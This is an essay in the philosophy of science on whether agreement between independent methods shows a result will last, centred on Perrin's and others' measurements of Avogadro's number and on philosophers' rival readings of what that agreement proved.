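# Agreement between independent methods as a sign that a theory will last

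## What does it mean for independent methods to converge?

Scientists tend to trust a result more when they have established it by several independent procedures. Coko (2020) calls this strategy multiple determination in *The Multiple Dimensions of Multiple Determination*. The standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of any substance. Physicists in the early twentieth century calculated it from phenomena as different as radioactivity and the jitter of specks in water, and got nearly the same figure. Philosophers still argue about what such agreement proves. A harder question is whether it can show in advance which scientific claims will survive when current theories are replaced.

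The reasoning is familiar from outside science. Suppose several people see a man arrive by cab at the scene of a crime and, without having spoken to each other, give the police the same licence number. The philosopher Wesley Salmon used this case in 1984 to argue that such agreement is strong evidence even if none of the witnesses is particularly reliable. *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (Hudson 2026) works through the case with ten witnesses and a plate of six random letters and digits, for which there are about two billion possibilities. A witness who guesses may name any of them, and one who misreads may get any of the six characters wrong, so ten people who err separately will almost never give the same number. The obvious explanation for their agreement is that all ten read what was on the plate. Philosophers call this a no-coincidence argument, which concludes that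 a claim is true because otherwise the agreement would be an improbable accident.

Hudson thinks philosophers greatly overrate arguments from independent agreement, and he gives a counterexample. Suppose ten witnesses report a cab's number, but the driver has a trick plate that displays a false one. All ten have normal eyesight and read the plate correctly, yet all are wrong about the cab's real number. Their agreement is evidence against errors that would differ from one witness to the next, but not against an error they all share, even if the witnesses were kept apart.

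### Determinations and their independence

A determination is a complete procedure, including its instruments and assumptions, that yields a value or a verdict. For a witness, it includes the eyes, the vantage point, the light and the memory. For a physicist, it includes the apparatus, the sample and the theory used to turn a pointer reading into a number, since a wrong theory can produce a wrong number from a perfect reading. Determinations converge when their results agree within their stated errors. For example, a result of 6.0 ± 0.3 from one laboratory converges with a result of 6.2 ± 0.2 from another. If both errors were 0.02, the same two values would be discordant, meaning that they differ by more than the stated errors allow.

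Verdicts are harder to compare than numbers. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga 2009) separates inconsistency, where one method supports a claim and another supports its denial, from incongruity, where the results are so different in type that they must be translated before they can be compared. Its example is the spread of influenza. At the time, clinicians tended to believe that the virus passes by contact, since outbreaks rarely scattered over long distances and nurses and doctors seldom caught it except from patients they had cared for closely. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought that it might travel through the air. Their evidence was mathematical models, animal studies with mixed results, and a case on a grounded aeroplane where the infected passengers' seats suggested airborne spread. The seating plan and the clinicians' experience are different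 types of evidence, so they can't be compared directly.

Stegenga holds that evidence from several methods is usually discordant, and that this is easy to miss because historians prefer success stories. He bases "usually" on an impression rather than a count, but his warning about selection is sound. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, give a similar warning about diagrams in which several arrows meet at one result. Whoever draws such a diagram has already decided that the arguments against the result carry little weight, and has left them out.

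Methods can be independent theoretically or statistically, and a pair can be independent in one sense but not the other. Two methods are theoretically independent if they do not rest on the same doubtful assumptions. Eronen (2015), in *Robustness and Reality*, gives the example of a mercury thermometer, which works by the expansion of a liquid, and a radiation thermometer, which detects the heat radiation a body gives off. These are theoretically independent in that a mistake about how mercury expands would not affect the radiation reading. Their readings are not statistically independent, because they rise and fall together, as they should when both follow the temperature.

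The word "doubtful" matters in that definition. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, suspect that no two methods ever rest on wholly separate background theories, and argue that they need not. If both rely on an overwhelmingly supported part of physics, such as wave optics, the overlap is harmless. It becomes a problem when there is a real chance that the shared assumption is false, because the false assumption could then be producing the agreement. Two methods can therefore lose their independence when scientists begin to doubt an assumption they share, even if the methods themselves haven't changed.

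Two results are genetically independent when each team reached its own without knowing of the other's or adjusting to it. Soler and colleagues note that philosophers rarely discuss this kind of independence, and they take an example from Andrew Pickering, a sociologist and historian of physics. In the 1970s two teams looked for weak neutral currents, a form of the weak nuclear force in which the interacting particles exchange no electric charge. One team used visual detectors and the other used electronic ones, which most people would accept as different enough in theory. But the visual team told the electronic team what it believed it had found. Such news gives experimenters a strong reason to look for interpretations of their data, and changes to their equipment, that lead to the same answer.

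How much this weakens the agreement depends on how much room the second team had to make adjustments. Soler and colleagues assume it had a lot, which critics can fairly dispute, but they also say that nothing guaranteed the team's success. On their account, the agreement was a real achievement but less of a coincidence than it looked. A milder dependence is routine in laboratories. Stegenga, following the philosopher William Bechtel, points out that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one. Agreement between two instruments shouldn't impress anyone if they were tuned to match.

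### Four kinds of agreement

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the subject its most common word, "robust". He called a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He described using several such methods as a way to "triangulate" on a phenomenon. People have since applied the word to at least four practices, which guard against different errors.

Repeating a measurement is different from checking it with an independent method. A chemist who weighs a sample twenty times on the same balance learns how far the readings scatter. If the balance reads two grams heavy, all twenty results will be two grams too high. Hudson concludes that replication confirms what a procedure yields, but that the truth of the result depends on how good the procedure is.

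Measuring one quantity in several ways is a stronger check than repeating one measurement, because the same error would have to recur in procedures that have little in common. Avogadro's number is famous for this kind of agreement. Hubertus Nederbragt, a contributor to the volume by Soler and colleagues, ranks the ways of checking a result on a scale. At the bottom, a scientist repeats a surprising observation to make sure it was not an accident. One step up, she varies the procedure but keeps its theoretical background. The next level uses methods based on different theories, such as light and electron microscopy, and at the top several independent theories support one larger body of theory. The scale is useful, but Soler and colleagues warn that real cases form a continuum and that scientists mostly decide by intuition where independence begins.

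A third practice is consilience, a term from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell. It occurs when a hypothesis framed to explain one class of facts also explains a different class without adjustment. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, explains the tides as well as the orbits of the planets. The measurements don't have to give the same number, since a tide table and a list of planetary positions have no quantity in common. Stegenga and Menon treat consilience as an older name for robustness, and put agreement on a quantity and joint support for a hypothesis under one heading. That suits a general account of evidence, but it obscures a difference in how much one must already accept. Anyone can see that two numbers match, but to see that tides and orbits support the same hypothesis, one has to accept the argument that leads from each of them to it.

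Finally, several models may give the same result. The ecologist Richard Levins observed in 1966 that biologists cannot model a population without making false simplifications, and suggested that they build several models with different simplifications and trust the results that all of them share. Eronen cites an example from economics. Models of where economic activity settles make various unrealistic assumptions about people's preferences and the cost of transport, but they all imply that activity clusters when economies of scale are high, market power is strong and transport is cheap. So the result probably does not depend on any one of the simplifications. But running the models does not detect anything, so Eronen distinguishes this practice from detection by several means. He reports that even its defenders want some empirical support before they draw conclusions about the world. They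 are right to want it, because the models have their main assumptions in common, and comparing the models would not reveal a false assumption that they all share.

### What may last

A claim is stable if its substance survives later evidence and changes of theory. The claim may be a number, the existence of some entity, a law or a whole theory, and one of these can survive when another does not.

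A measurement can remain accurate after scientists abandon the theory they used to explain it. Lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius whether one takes heat to be a fluid, as many chemists did in the eighteenth century, or the motion of molecules.

Scientists can keep an entity in their theories after revising their first description of it. Eronen's example is a rare type of cell in the retina. In the late 1960s, the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from cats' ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Among hundreds, they found three that responded slowly to light, and more strongly the brighter it was. They named these cells "luminance units" but admitted that it was risky to treat them as a distinct category on so little evidence. Decades later, researchers in a separate line of work found ganglion cells that contain their own light-sensitive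 pigment and respond even when every signal from the rods and cones is blocked. These make up between one and three per cent of ganglion cells, and biologists can now identify them by staining, by electrical recording and by experiments that disable a gene. They are very likely the cells that Barlow and Levick saw. Biologists have dropped the old label and now describe the cells in far more detail. Because the evidence for the cells changed while the cells themselves did not, Eronen ties robustness to a scientific community at a particular time.

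Laws often survive as approximations. Engineers still use Newton's inverse-square law to plan the paths of spacecraft, although general relativity has replaced his force between distant bodies. A whole theory has the most ways to fail, because it contains values, entities and laws as well as an account of what lies behind them. Philosophers who hold that successful science describes the world more or less truly have mostly stopped defending whole theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* lists the narrower positions they now take. Some trust only the entities that scientists can manipulate, others only the structure of relations that a theory describes, and others only the "working posits" on which its successes depend. Agreement between methods bears most directly on the smallest of these claims, those about values. Similarly, ten matching reports of a cab's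 licence number are good evidence for the number, but hardly any evidence for a story about why the man took the cab.

A claim can also survive without being true. Soler and colleagues describe another way a claim can become solid, which Wimsatt called generative entrenchment. A claim is entrenched when so much later work depends on it that scientists can hardly proceed without it. Such a claim might last because giving it up would ruin that work, regardless of how many methods agree on it.

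### The missing rival

Scientists have repeatedly accepted theories that worked well and later replaced them, so success alone does not show that a theory will last. The philosopher Kyle Stanford adds that the replacement was typically an unconceived alternative, a serious rival that fitted the older evidence just as well but that nobody had thought of when the older theory was accepted. Defenders of science reply that the parts of the old theories responsible for their success survived in the new ones. Critics suspect hindsight, since it is easy to pick out the parts that deserved to survive once one knows which parts did. A useful sign of stability would therefore have to be recognizable before a rival appears. Convergence is a natural candidate because scientists can examine it with what they already have, by comparing their methods' results and asking which assumptions the methods share.

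An argument from agreement compares how likely the agreement would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The obstacle is that "false" covers more than the rivals somebody has named. It includes the catch-all hypothesis, which states that some alternative not on the list is true. A detective can check whether the gardener's boots fit the footprints, but he can't check the boots of an unidentified "someone else". The philosopher Bas van Fraassen makes the related complaint that scientists who choose the best theory they have may be choosing "the best of a bad lot". In the case of the cab, the police might list guesswork, collusion and poor light as alternatives, and ten separate witnesses who agree in full daylight would rule out all three. The trick plate belongs to the catch-all until somebody thinks of it, and if the driver had one, the police should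 still expect ten matching reports.

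## How did Perrin and others measure Avogadro's number?

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in one mole of a substance, about 6.022 × 10²³. A mole of hydrogen weighs about 2 grams and a mole of water about 18. Chemists in 1900 knew the ratios between such weights, so they knew that a water molecule is about nine times as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, but they needed N to find the weight of either in grams. One water molecule weighs 18 grams divided by N. The French physicist Jean Perrin gave his measurements of N as multiples of 10²². On that scale the modern value is 60.2, and a result of 68 means 6.8 × 10²³.

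### Why physicists and chemists doubted molecules

In 1900, scientists still disagreed about whether molecules existed. *Evident atoms* (Bigg, 2008) describes how chemists had argued through the nineteenth century over whether atoms were real or only a useful way to track the proportions in which substances combine. The more empirically minded refused to assume things that nobody had seen. Physicists had a different worry. The kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, explained a great deal about gases but seemed to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics. That law rules out, for instance, a ship powered only by heat drawn from the sea. But if heat is molecular motion, chance collisions could occasionally turn a little of it into work. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann concluded that the law holds only with very high probability, which many physicists found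 hard to accept.

Physicists had estimated the size of molecules before Perrin. Merz (1906) cites an 1883 lecture in which Lord Kelvin used four lines of reasoning, from light, contact electricity, capillary attraction and the kinetic theory of gases. They agreed only that the diameter was between a ten-millionth and a hundred-millionth of a centimetre, a tenfold range that corresponds to a thousandfold range in volume.

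Perrin planned a stronger argument for molecules years before he had the data for it. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, traces the plan to a 1901 article. In that article, Perrin saw nothing remarkable in the kinetic theory's ability to explain the behaviour of gases, because physicists had designed it to do so. But he thought the argument for molecules would be very strong if quite different phenomena gave similar values for the same molecular quantities.

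Perrin found the phenomenon he needed in Brownian movement, the endless irregular jiggling of microscopic particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in particles from pollen, and then in powdered glass, rocks and a fragment of the Sphinx. In *Controlling the Unobservable*, Coko (2024) shows how later investigators changed one circumstance after another and ruled out possible causes without identifying the actual one. In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, Perrin (1910) gives most credit to Léon Gouy, who found in 1888 that the movement was the same at night in the country as by day near a busy street, and that cutting the light a thousandfold made no difference. Collisions with molecules were the best explanation left, but nobody had shown that whatever was hitting the particles had the energy that the kinetic theory predicts for molecules.

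### Grains that behave like heavy molecules

Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. At ordinary temperatures its density halves every 6 kilometres. The heavier a gas's molecules, the shorter this distance. At 0 °C it is 5 kilometres for oxygen and 80 for hydrogen, whose molecules are sixteen times lighter. Perrin guessed that grains suspended in water would behave the same way, as if each were one enormous molecule. If so, the concentration of grains that each weigh a hundred million times as much as an air molecule should halve over a hundred-millionth of the height. One can weigh a grain, so comparing the two heights gives the weight of the molecule.

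For this he needed grains of equal size. He used gamboge, a yellow pigment made from dried tree latex, which breaks up into tiny spheres when rubbed under water. He sorted the grains by repeatedly spinning the mixture in a centrifuge, where the larger ones settle first. Perrin (1916) reports in *Atoms* that his most careful sorting began with a kilogram of gamboge and yielded, after several months, a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains. He measured their density by three methods, which for one lot gave 1.1942, 1.194 and 1.195 grams per cubic centimetre. He also determined their radius in three ways. He measured rows of dried grains, counted the grains in a known mass, and timed how fast a cloud of them sank. The sinking speed gives the radius by Stokes's law, the formula for the drag on a sphere that moves slowly through a fluid.

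Perrin then sealed a drop of the emulsion in a cell a tenth of a millimetre deep and looked at it from above. Through a powerful microscope, only the grains within about a thousandth of a millimetre of one level look sharp, so he could count them level by level. Because nobody can count hundreds of moving grains at a glance, he fitted the eyepiece with a screen with a needle hole in it, so that he saw five or six grains at most, and wrote down the number at regular intervals. The distribution settled within about three hours and was practically the same after fifteen days.

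The best-known series used grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Perrin counted 13,000 of them at four levels, each 30 micrometres above the last, and found concentrations in the ratio 100 : 47 : 22.6 : 12. An exact geometric series would be 100 : 48 : 23 : 11.1. So a rise of 30 micrometres did roughly what 6 kilometres does in air. The law behind the series is

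(RT/N) × ln(n₀/n) = (4/3)πa³ × (Δ − δ) × g × h

The right-hand side is the work needed to lift one grain of radius a through a height h in water. It is the product of the grain's volume, the difference between its density Δ and the water's density δ, the acceleration of gravity g, and h. On the left, n₀ and n are the concentrations at the lower and upper levels, T is the absolute temperature, and R is the gas constant, which physicists knew from the pressure of ordinary gases. Perrin could measure everything in the equation except N.

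Using Perrin's figures, a sphere of that radius has a volume of 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres. The gamboge was denser than the water by 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre, so the excess mass of a grain is 8.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and lifting it 30 micrometres takes 2.43 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 20 °C, or 293 K, RT is 2,436 joules per mole. Multiplying this by the natural logarithm of 2, for a concentration that halves over that height, gives 1,688 joules per mole. Dividing by the work per grain gives N = 6.95 × 10²³, or 69.5 in Perrin's units of 10²². The concentration actually fell by slightly more than half per step, and using the whole drop from 100 to 12 over 90 micrometres gives about 71, compared with the 70.5 that Perrin published.

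A single result might have been a fluke, so Perrin and his students changed the conditions. They used grains whose volumes differed by a factor of fifty, replaced gamboge with mastic, another resin, and varied the temperature from −9 to 60 °C. They also suspended grains in a mixture of glycerine and a little water that was 125 times as viscous as water and denser than the grains, so the grains gathered at the top. In all these experiments, N stayed between 65 × 10²² and 72 × 10²².

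The figure of 70.5 is about 17 per cent too high. Because the formula contains the cube of the radius, a radius only 5 per cent too small would explain the whole excess. Perrin had no reason to suspect this, since two methods had given him radii of 0.212 and 0.213 micrometres. If the radius was wrong, both methods had given nearly the same wrong value. He came to doubt that the grains were uniform enough, and repeated the experiment with a better batch of radius 0.367 micrometres. This gave 68.2, which is still 13 per cent too high.

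### Einstein's formula and the tests that failed

Albert Einstein had published another way of getting N from Brownian movement in 1905. Earlier observers had tried to measure the speed of the grains, but a grain's path is so jagged that its apparent speed depends on how often one looks. Einstein used the straight-line distance between a grain's positions at the start and end of a given time. His formula is

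x² = RTt / (3πηaN)

Here x² is the average of the squared displacements along one axis in time t, and η is the viscosity of the liquid. The formula follows from the balance in the height experiment. By Stokes's law, a grain of effective weight w sinks at a speed of w/(6πηa). In a settled emulsion, diffusion must carry grains upwards as fast as gravity brings them down. The exponential distribution then fixes the diffusion coefficient at RT/(6πηaN), which does not depend on the weight. Einstein showed that if the movement is completely irregular, the same coefficient equals x²/(2t), and equating the two expressions gives the formula. A grain therefore gets, on average, only twice as far in four times the time.

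Coko describes three attempts to test the formula and counts them all as failures. The Svedberg claimed to have roughly confirmed it, but Perrin objected that Svedberg's displacements were six or seven times too large and that he had mistaken the movement for an oscillation. Max Seddig compared cinnabar grains in water at 17 °C and at 90 °C. According to the formula, they should have moved about twice as far in the hotter water, mainly because it is less viscous, and he found that they moved 2.2 times as far. Perrin was more lenient than Coko and attributed the difference to experimental error. Seddig accepted that he had not verified the formula and blamed his method.

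The most damaging result came from Victor Henri, who filmed the grains at the Collège de France in 1908 and concluded that the formula did not apply to them. His result fitted the view, still held by many French physicists, that electric forces from ions in the liquid helped to drive Brownian movement. It therefore cast doubt on the claim that molecular motion was the only cause, as well as on the formula.

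Perrin at first distrusted Einstein's formula. He was sure of his height experiments and supposed that the derivation contained an unjustified assumption. The physicists Aimé Cotton and Paul Langevin persuaded him to test it anyway, with the grains whose radius he already knew. He and his students marked a grain's position on paper every 30 seconds, using a device that showed the microscope image and the drawing at once. By 1909 about 3,000 displacements had given N = 70.5, the same as the height experiments. In later series N stayed near 70, even though the heaviest grains had more than 15,000 times the mass of the lightest.

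Perrin published enough detail for a reader to check one case. For grains of radius 0.367 micrometres, 500 horizontal displacements over 30 seconds had a root-mean-square length of 7.84 micrometres. If the water was at 20 °C, Einstein's formula gives an N of about 69 × 10²².

Perrin showed that the formula held over a huge range of conditions, but he never explained Henri's discordant result. He thought the filming method was sound and admitted, "I do not know what source of error falsified the results." Coko says that Perrin conclusively resolved the discordance, which is true only of the formula. Perrin outweighed Henri's result with more and better measurements, which is a weaker reason to reject it than finding the mistake would have been.

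These measurements also had much in common with the height experiments. Perrin knew which value to expect, and he used the same grains. He tried to guard against the first problem in his most accurate series by following whichever grain first appeared in the centre of the field, then moving the slide and doing the same again. The easiest grains to see are slightly larger than average, and choosing them would have raised N a little. An error in the grains' radius would have made the two results differ, because N depends on the cube of the radius in one formula and on the radius itself in the other. The results were 68.2 and 68.8, within 1 per cent of each other, and both 13 or 14 per cent too high. Either the experiments shared some other error or they had separate errors of about the same size.

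Einstein had also worked out how fast a grain should turn. The mean square angle of rotation about an axis in time t is RTt/(4πηa³N). A sphere one micrometre across should turn about 8 degrees in a hundredth of a second, which is too fast to see, and it has no marks to follow. So Perrin made much larger spheres, about 13 micrometres across, and chose ones with small flaws inside that he could watch. To stop them sinking, he dissolved urea in the water until its density matched theirs, since nearly everything else he tried made the spheres clump. About 200 measurements gave an average turn of 14.5 degrees per minute, which implies an N of 65. The formula gives 14 degrees if N is 69. According to Coko, Perrin's main aim was to test an assumption in the formula rather than to get another value of N. The formula assumes that a grain has, on average, as much energy of rotation as of movement from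 place to place, and he wanted to know whether that held for grains so large.

### Gases, furnaces and radium

Other physicists reached N without looking at grains at all. One of the older routes starts from the viscosity of gases. When one layer of gas slides over another, molecules that cross between them carry momentum and slow the faster layer down. They carry it further if they fly further between collisions, so the viscosity gives the average distance between collisions, about a tenth of a micrometre in oxygen. This distance L depends on how large a target the molecules present:

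πND² = v / (L√2)

where D is a molecule's diameter and v the volume of a mole of the gas. A few large molecules can present the same target as many small ones, so a second equation is needed to separate N from D. It comes from Johannes van der Waals, who corrected the gas law for the space that the molecules themselves take up. That space is πND³/6, and it can be worked out from how a compressed gas departs from the simple law. For argon it is 7.5 cubic centimetres per mole, which makes D 2.85 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres and N 62.

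Perrin put the uncertainty of this value at about 30 per cent, because the derivation treats molecules as hard spheres. He preferred argon because its molecules are single atoms. The same calculation gave 40 for oxygen, 45 for nitrogen and 50 for carbon monoxide. In 1908 he had compared his first height result, 67, with a viscosity value of about 70. In the book the viscosity value is 62, and he calls its agreement with the grain results decisive. Both comparisons were loose, because many other results would also have agreed within 30 per cent.

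Black-body radiation is the light and heat that come out of a small hole in a hot furnace. Its spectrum depends on the temperature and not on what the walls are made of. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for this spectrum with two constants, h and k. The constant h sets the size of the units in which the walls exchange energy with the radiation, and k converts temperature into energy. The wavelength at which the radiation is strongest depends on h/k, while the total energy depends on k⁴/h³, so measuring both gives each constant separately. The constant k is the gas constant per molecule, R/N, so dividing R by k gives N. Planck obtained 61 × 10²². H. A. Lorentz, who also worked from the theory of this radiation, obtained 77 × 10²².

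Radioactivity came closest to an actual count of atoms. Radium emits alpha particles, which are helium atoms that have lost their electrons. Each particle makes a tiny flash when it hits a suitable screen, and in a different apparatus it makes an electrometer needle jerk. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger found that the two methods gave equal numbers, and that a gram of radium by itself emits 34 billion alpha particles a second. Other measurements showed that the same gram produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium gas a year. The number of particles emitted in a year is therefore the number of atoms in 39 cubic millimetres of helium. Scaling this up to 22,400 cubic centimetres, the volume of a mole of gas, gives 62 × 10²² atoms per mole.

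Physicists used alpha particles to find N in three more ways. Rutherford and Geiger caught a known number of them, measured their total charge, and halved the charge per particle to get the elementary charge, since each particle carries two. Dividing the charge of a mole of singly charged ions, known from electrolysis, by the elementary charge gives N. Physicists also knew what fraction of a sample of radium decays each second, so by counting the alpha particles they could work out how many atoms the sample contained. Finally, almost all the heat that radium gives off is the kinetic energy of its alpha particles, so they could use the heat and the particles' speed and number to find the mass of each particle, and from that N.

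### The table in *Les Atomes*

Perrin closed his book with a table of thirteen values of Avogadro's number, N. Two of them come from the scattering of light. Molecules in a fluid are never spread quite evenly, and the fewer there are, the larger the chance variations in density. These variations scatter light, which makes the sky blue and turns a fluid milky near its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. N can be calculated from the strength of the scattering. The entry for charged spheres comes from measuring the elementary charge through the motion of small charged particles in a gas.

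| Phenomenon | N (× 10²²) | Difference from 60.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | +3% |
| Brownian movement: height distribution | 68.3 | +13% |
| Brownian movement: displacements | 68.8 | +14% |
| Brownian movement: rotations | 65 | +8% |
| Brownian movement: diffusion | 69 | +15% |
| Density variations: critical opalescence | 75 | +25% |
| Density variations: blue of the sky | 60 (?) | 0% |
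| Black-body spectrum | 64 | +6% |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 68 | +13% |
| Radioactivity: charge of alpha particles | 62.5 | +4% |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 | +6% |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 | +18% |
| Radioactivity: energy radiated | 60 | 0% |

The question mark is Perrin's. His values run from 60 to 75 and average 66, about 10 per cent above the modern value, which metrologists have since fixed by definition. Eleven of the thirteen are too high and the other two are almost exactly right. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, a set this lopsided would turn up about once in 45 tries, which suggests that some of the errors were not independent. Perrin trusted the grain measurements most and adopted 68.5 as his best value, which is further from the modern value than the old viscosity estimate, despite that estimate's 30 per cent uncertainty.

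Perrin also pointed out that eliminating N from the thirteen equations leaves twelve that contain only observable quantities. With one of these, someone can measure the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron and predict how fast grains a micrometre across will diffuse in water. He concluded that the existence of molecules had "a probability bordering on certainty", although philosophers still dispute what the agreement proved.

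### Coko's conditions

Philosophers often present the case as a simple no-coincidence argument. Coko thinks this leaves out most of what made the argument persuasive, and lists nine features that gave it strength.

1. The methods agreed on a number. Gouy's observations had supported molecules too, but they gave no value that anyone could compare with the kinetic theory.
2. The values were close, considering what they might have been. If the grains had all sunk to the bottom, N would have come out infinite, and if they had stayed evenly spread, zero.
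3. There were many determinations. Thirteen overstates it somewhat, because all four radioactive values depend on counting alpha particles, and a count 10 per cent too high would raise all four by 10 per cent.
4. They rested on different theoretical assumptions. The viscosity calculation treats molecules as hard spheres, for example, and the height experiment does not.
5. They were genetically independent. Perrin remarked on his luck that most of the other researchers had worked at the same time as he did, without knowing each other's results. This does not hold for his own displacement measurements.
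6. The phenomena were unrelated. Before the molecular theory, nobody had a reason to connect a furnace's glow with the helium that radium gives off.
7. Some of the determinations were of high quality. Perrin believed that only patience and time limited the precision of the height experiment.
8. The final set contained no discordant value. It also left out Henri's measurements, whose error nobody had found.
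9. When discordant results did appear, Perrin answered them with new experiments, as he did after Henri's film.

Coko then turns these features into a general list of conditions for judging other cases, nearly all of which are matters of degree. He adds that agreement counts for more when the result is complex, a condition that the case of N illustrates less directly. Two methods will often agree by luck on a yes-or-no answer, but almost never on a long list of details.

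## What did the agreement on Avogadro's number prove?

Thirteen procedures gave values of N between 60 and 75 × 10²². Inferring from this agreement that molecules exist requires a further argument, and philosophers disagree about what that argument is. Some think the agreement revealed a common cause. Others think it made a theory's quantities measurable without showing the theory to be true, or that most of the evidence came from one good method. The history of the case raises problems for each of these readings.

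### From agreement to a cause

Salmon treats the physicists like the witnesses to the cab. He concludes from their agreement that the results have a common cause, and that it lies in the molecules. The idea of a common cause comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined it by probabilities. Suppose A and B occur together more often than chance would allow, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). A common cause C accounts for this only if A and B are independent once C is given:

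P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

If two guests fall ill after a dinner, their illnesses are correlated. But among people who all ate the same bad fish, one guest's illness doesn't make another's more likely.

The witnesses fit this pattern better than the physicists do. All ten witnesses saw the same number plate, but the molecules that jostled Perrin's grains had no effect on Rutherford's radium. The experiments had a general fact in common, that matter consists of particles and a mole of any substance contains the same number of them. That fact could explain the agreement, but it is a theory about all matter, which is a much bolder conclusion than that a certain cab drove past.

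The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued for a narrower conclusion. She distrusts arguments that a theory is true because it explains the facts, since another theory might explain them equally well. She makes an exception for causes, which experimenters can test by controlling the circumstances. If water around the roots explains why her lemon tree's leaves are yellow, then the water must be there. *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence* (Mayo, 1986) reconstructs how she applies this to Perrin. If physicists had misunderstood the processes linking molecules to their measurements, their results might have been artefacts of the experiments. But it would be an absurd coincidence for artefacts all to agree. So the results are genuine, and the physicists understood the processes well enough.

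Mayo rejects the last step. Agreement makes it unlikely that chance or faulty equipment produced the results, but it does not identify what did. She imagines a photograph with a halo of light around someone's head. If the halo persists with other cameras and in other laboratories, a pinhole in the film box did not cause it, but a mirror or a stained-glass window still might have. The history supports her, because physicists had similar estimates of molecular sizes long before Perrin's work, and some took them as a sign that forces between molecules, not just random collisions, drove Brownian movement.

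Mayo holds that evidence supports a cause only if the evidence is probable when that cause is at work and very improbable otherwise. She thinks Perrin met the second requirement when he studied how individual grains moved. A vibration or a current in the liquid would push neighbouring grains in the same direction. If molecular collisions cause the motion, each grain should move independently, and its displacements along any line should follow the bell curve of random errors, with a mean of zero and a variance of 2Dt, where D is the diffusion coefficient. Perrin therefore had to check the shape of the distribution before he could use its width to calculate Avogadro's number. In his series of 500 displacements, about 316 should have been shorter than the root-mean-square length, and only about 9 should have been more than twice that length. His counts were close to the predictions across the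 whole range.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein also gives the elimination of rival causes a large role in Perrin's argument. According to Chen and Hricko's *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Achinstein holds that Perrin first ruled out other causes of the movement, such as traffic and convection currents, and then argued that his results were very probable if molecules existed. This account fits the order of events better than Salmon's, because Gouy and others had eliminated many rival causes before anyone compared thirteen values of N. The agreement therefore strengthened a hypothesis that was already plausible.

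### Measurement relative to a theory

These readings all assume that Perrin's work mattered because it proved that molecules exist. In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) argues instead that it mattered because Perrin found a way to measure quantities in the kinetic theory that nobody had been able to measure satisfactorily. Van Fraassen calls this empirical grounding.

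His model is an old dispute about Newton. Followers of Descartes complained that mass and force were occult qualities, since all one can observe directly is lengths and times. The Newtonians replied that they could measure mass. In Atwood's machine, for example, two weights M and m hang from a string over a pulley, and their acceleration is proportional to (M − m)/(M + m), which gives the ratio of the masses. But this only works if the machine obeys Newton's laws, so a Cartesian could object that the measurement assumes what it should prove. Van Fraassen thinks the objection demands something that no theory can provide. A theory's quantities can only be measured relative to the theory, and he takes two conditions for doing this properly from the mathematician Hermann Weyl:

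- **Determinability:** for every significant quantity in the theory, there are conditions in which someone can work out its value from measurements, using the theory's own equations where necessary.
- **Concordance:** different ways of working out the value give the same result.

A theory could pass just because it is used to interpret every measurement in its favour. Van Fraassen therefore adds a condition from the philosopher Clark Glymour, that the same measurements could have come out in a way that refuted the hypothesis. The gas law PV = RT, with R unknown, is an example. If a gas has P = 2, V = 3 and T = 30 in some system of units, R must be 0.2. A second measurement with P = 3, V = 1 and T = 15 also gives 0.2. Had the second temperature been 11, no single value of R would have fitted both measurements, so they test the law even though the law is used to calculate R.

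Nineteenth-century atomic theory often failed these conditions. John Dalton's version included the proportions in which elements combine, the structures of molecules and the relative weights of atoms. Any two of these determine the third, but chemists could measure only the proportions. Later hypotheses gave them relative weights, but some of the measurements then conflicted. In the 1820s Jean-Baptiste Dumas found vapour densities for mercury and sulphur that seemed to contradict Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. He later said that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science, because experiments could not settle the properties of atoms. Philosophers often quote this remark as hostility to unobservable things, but van Fraassen points out that in the preceding sentence Dumas said what he thought atoms were, namely groups of molecules.

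The heat capacity of gases was a longer-lasting problem. According to the kinetic theory, a gas's energy is shared equally among the n independent ways its molecules can move, so the ratio of its heat capacity at constant pressure to that at constant volume should be (n + 2)/n. Smooth hard spheres can only travel in three dimensions, so n = 3 and the ratio is 5/3, or 1.67. The measured ratio for common gases was 1.4, which requires n = 5, but there was no good mechanical reason to exclude vibration, which would make n larger. Maxwell said in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis", and physicists were still discussing it at the 1911 Solvay Conference, where Perrin presented his results.

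On van Fraassen's reading, Perrin's height experiments made it possible to determine the remaining molecular quantities, and his displacement experiments gave values that agreed. Physicists then had good reason to stop looking for a non-atomic way to model matter. The results did not prove that molecules exist, and van Fraassen finds it strange that people read them as proof.

George Smith and Raghav Seth give a related account in their 2020 book on Perrin. They treat his experiments as theory-mediated measurements, in which a physicist measures one quantity and uses a theory to infer another that can't be measured directly. Perrin measured the average kinetic energy of his grains. To get N, he had to assume that the molecules of the liquid had the same average energy. He knew that this was a hypothesis, and wrote that it "cannot be averred without hesitation". Other methods soon gave lower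 values of N, including the 60.6 that Robert Millikan got in 1913 from the charge on oil drops. If both that figure and Perrin's 68.5 had been right, the grains would have had about 12 per cent less energy than the molecules. The agreement was therefore too loose to verify Perrin's assumption closely.

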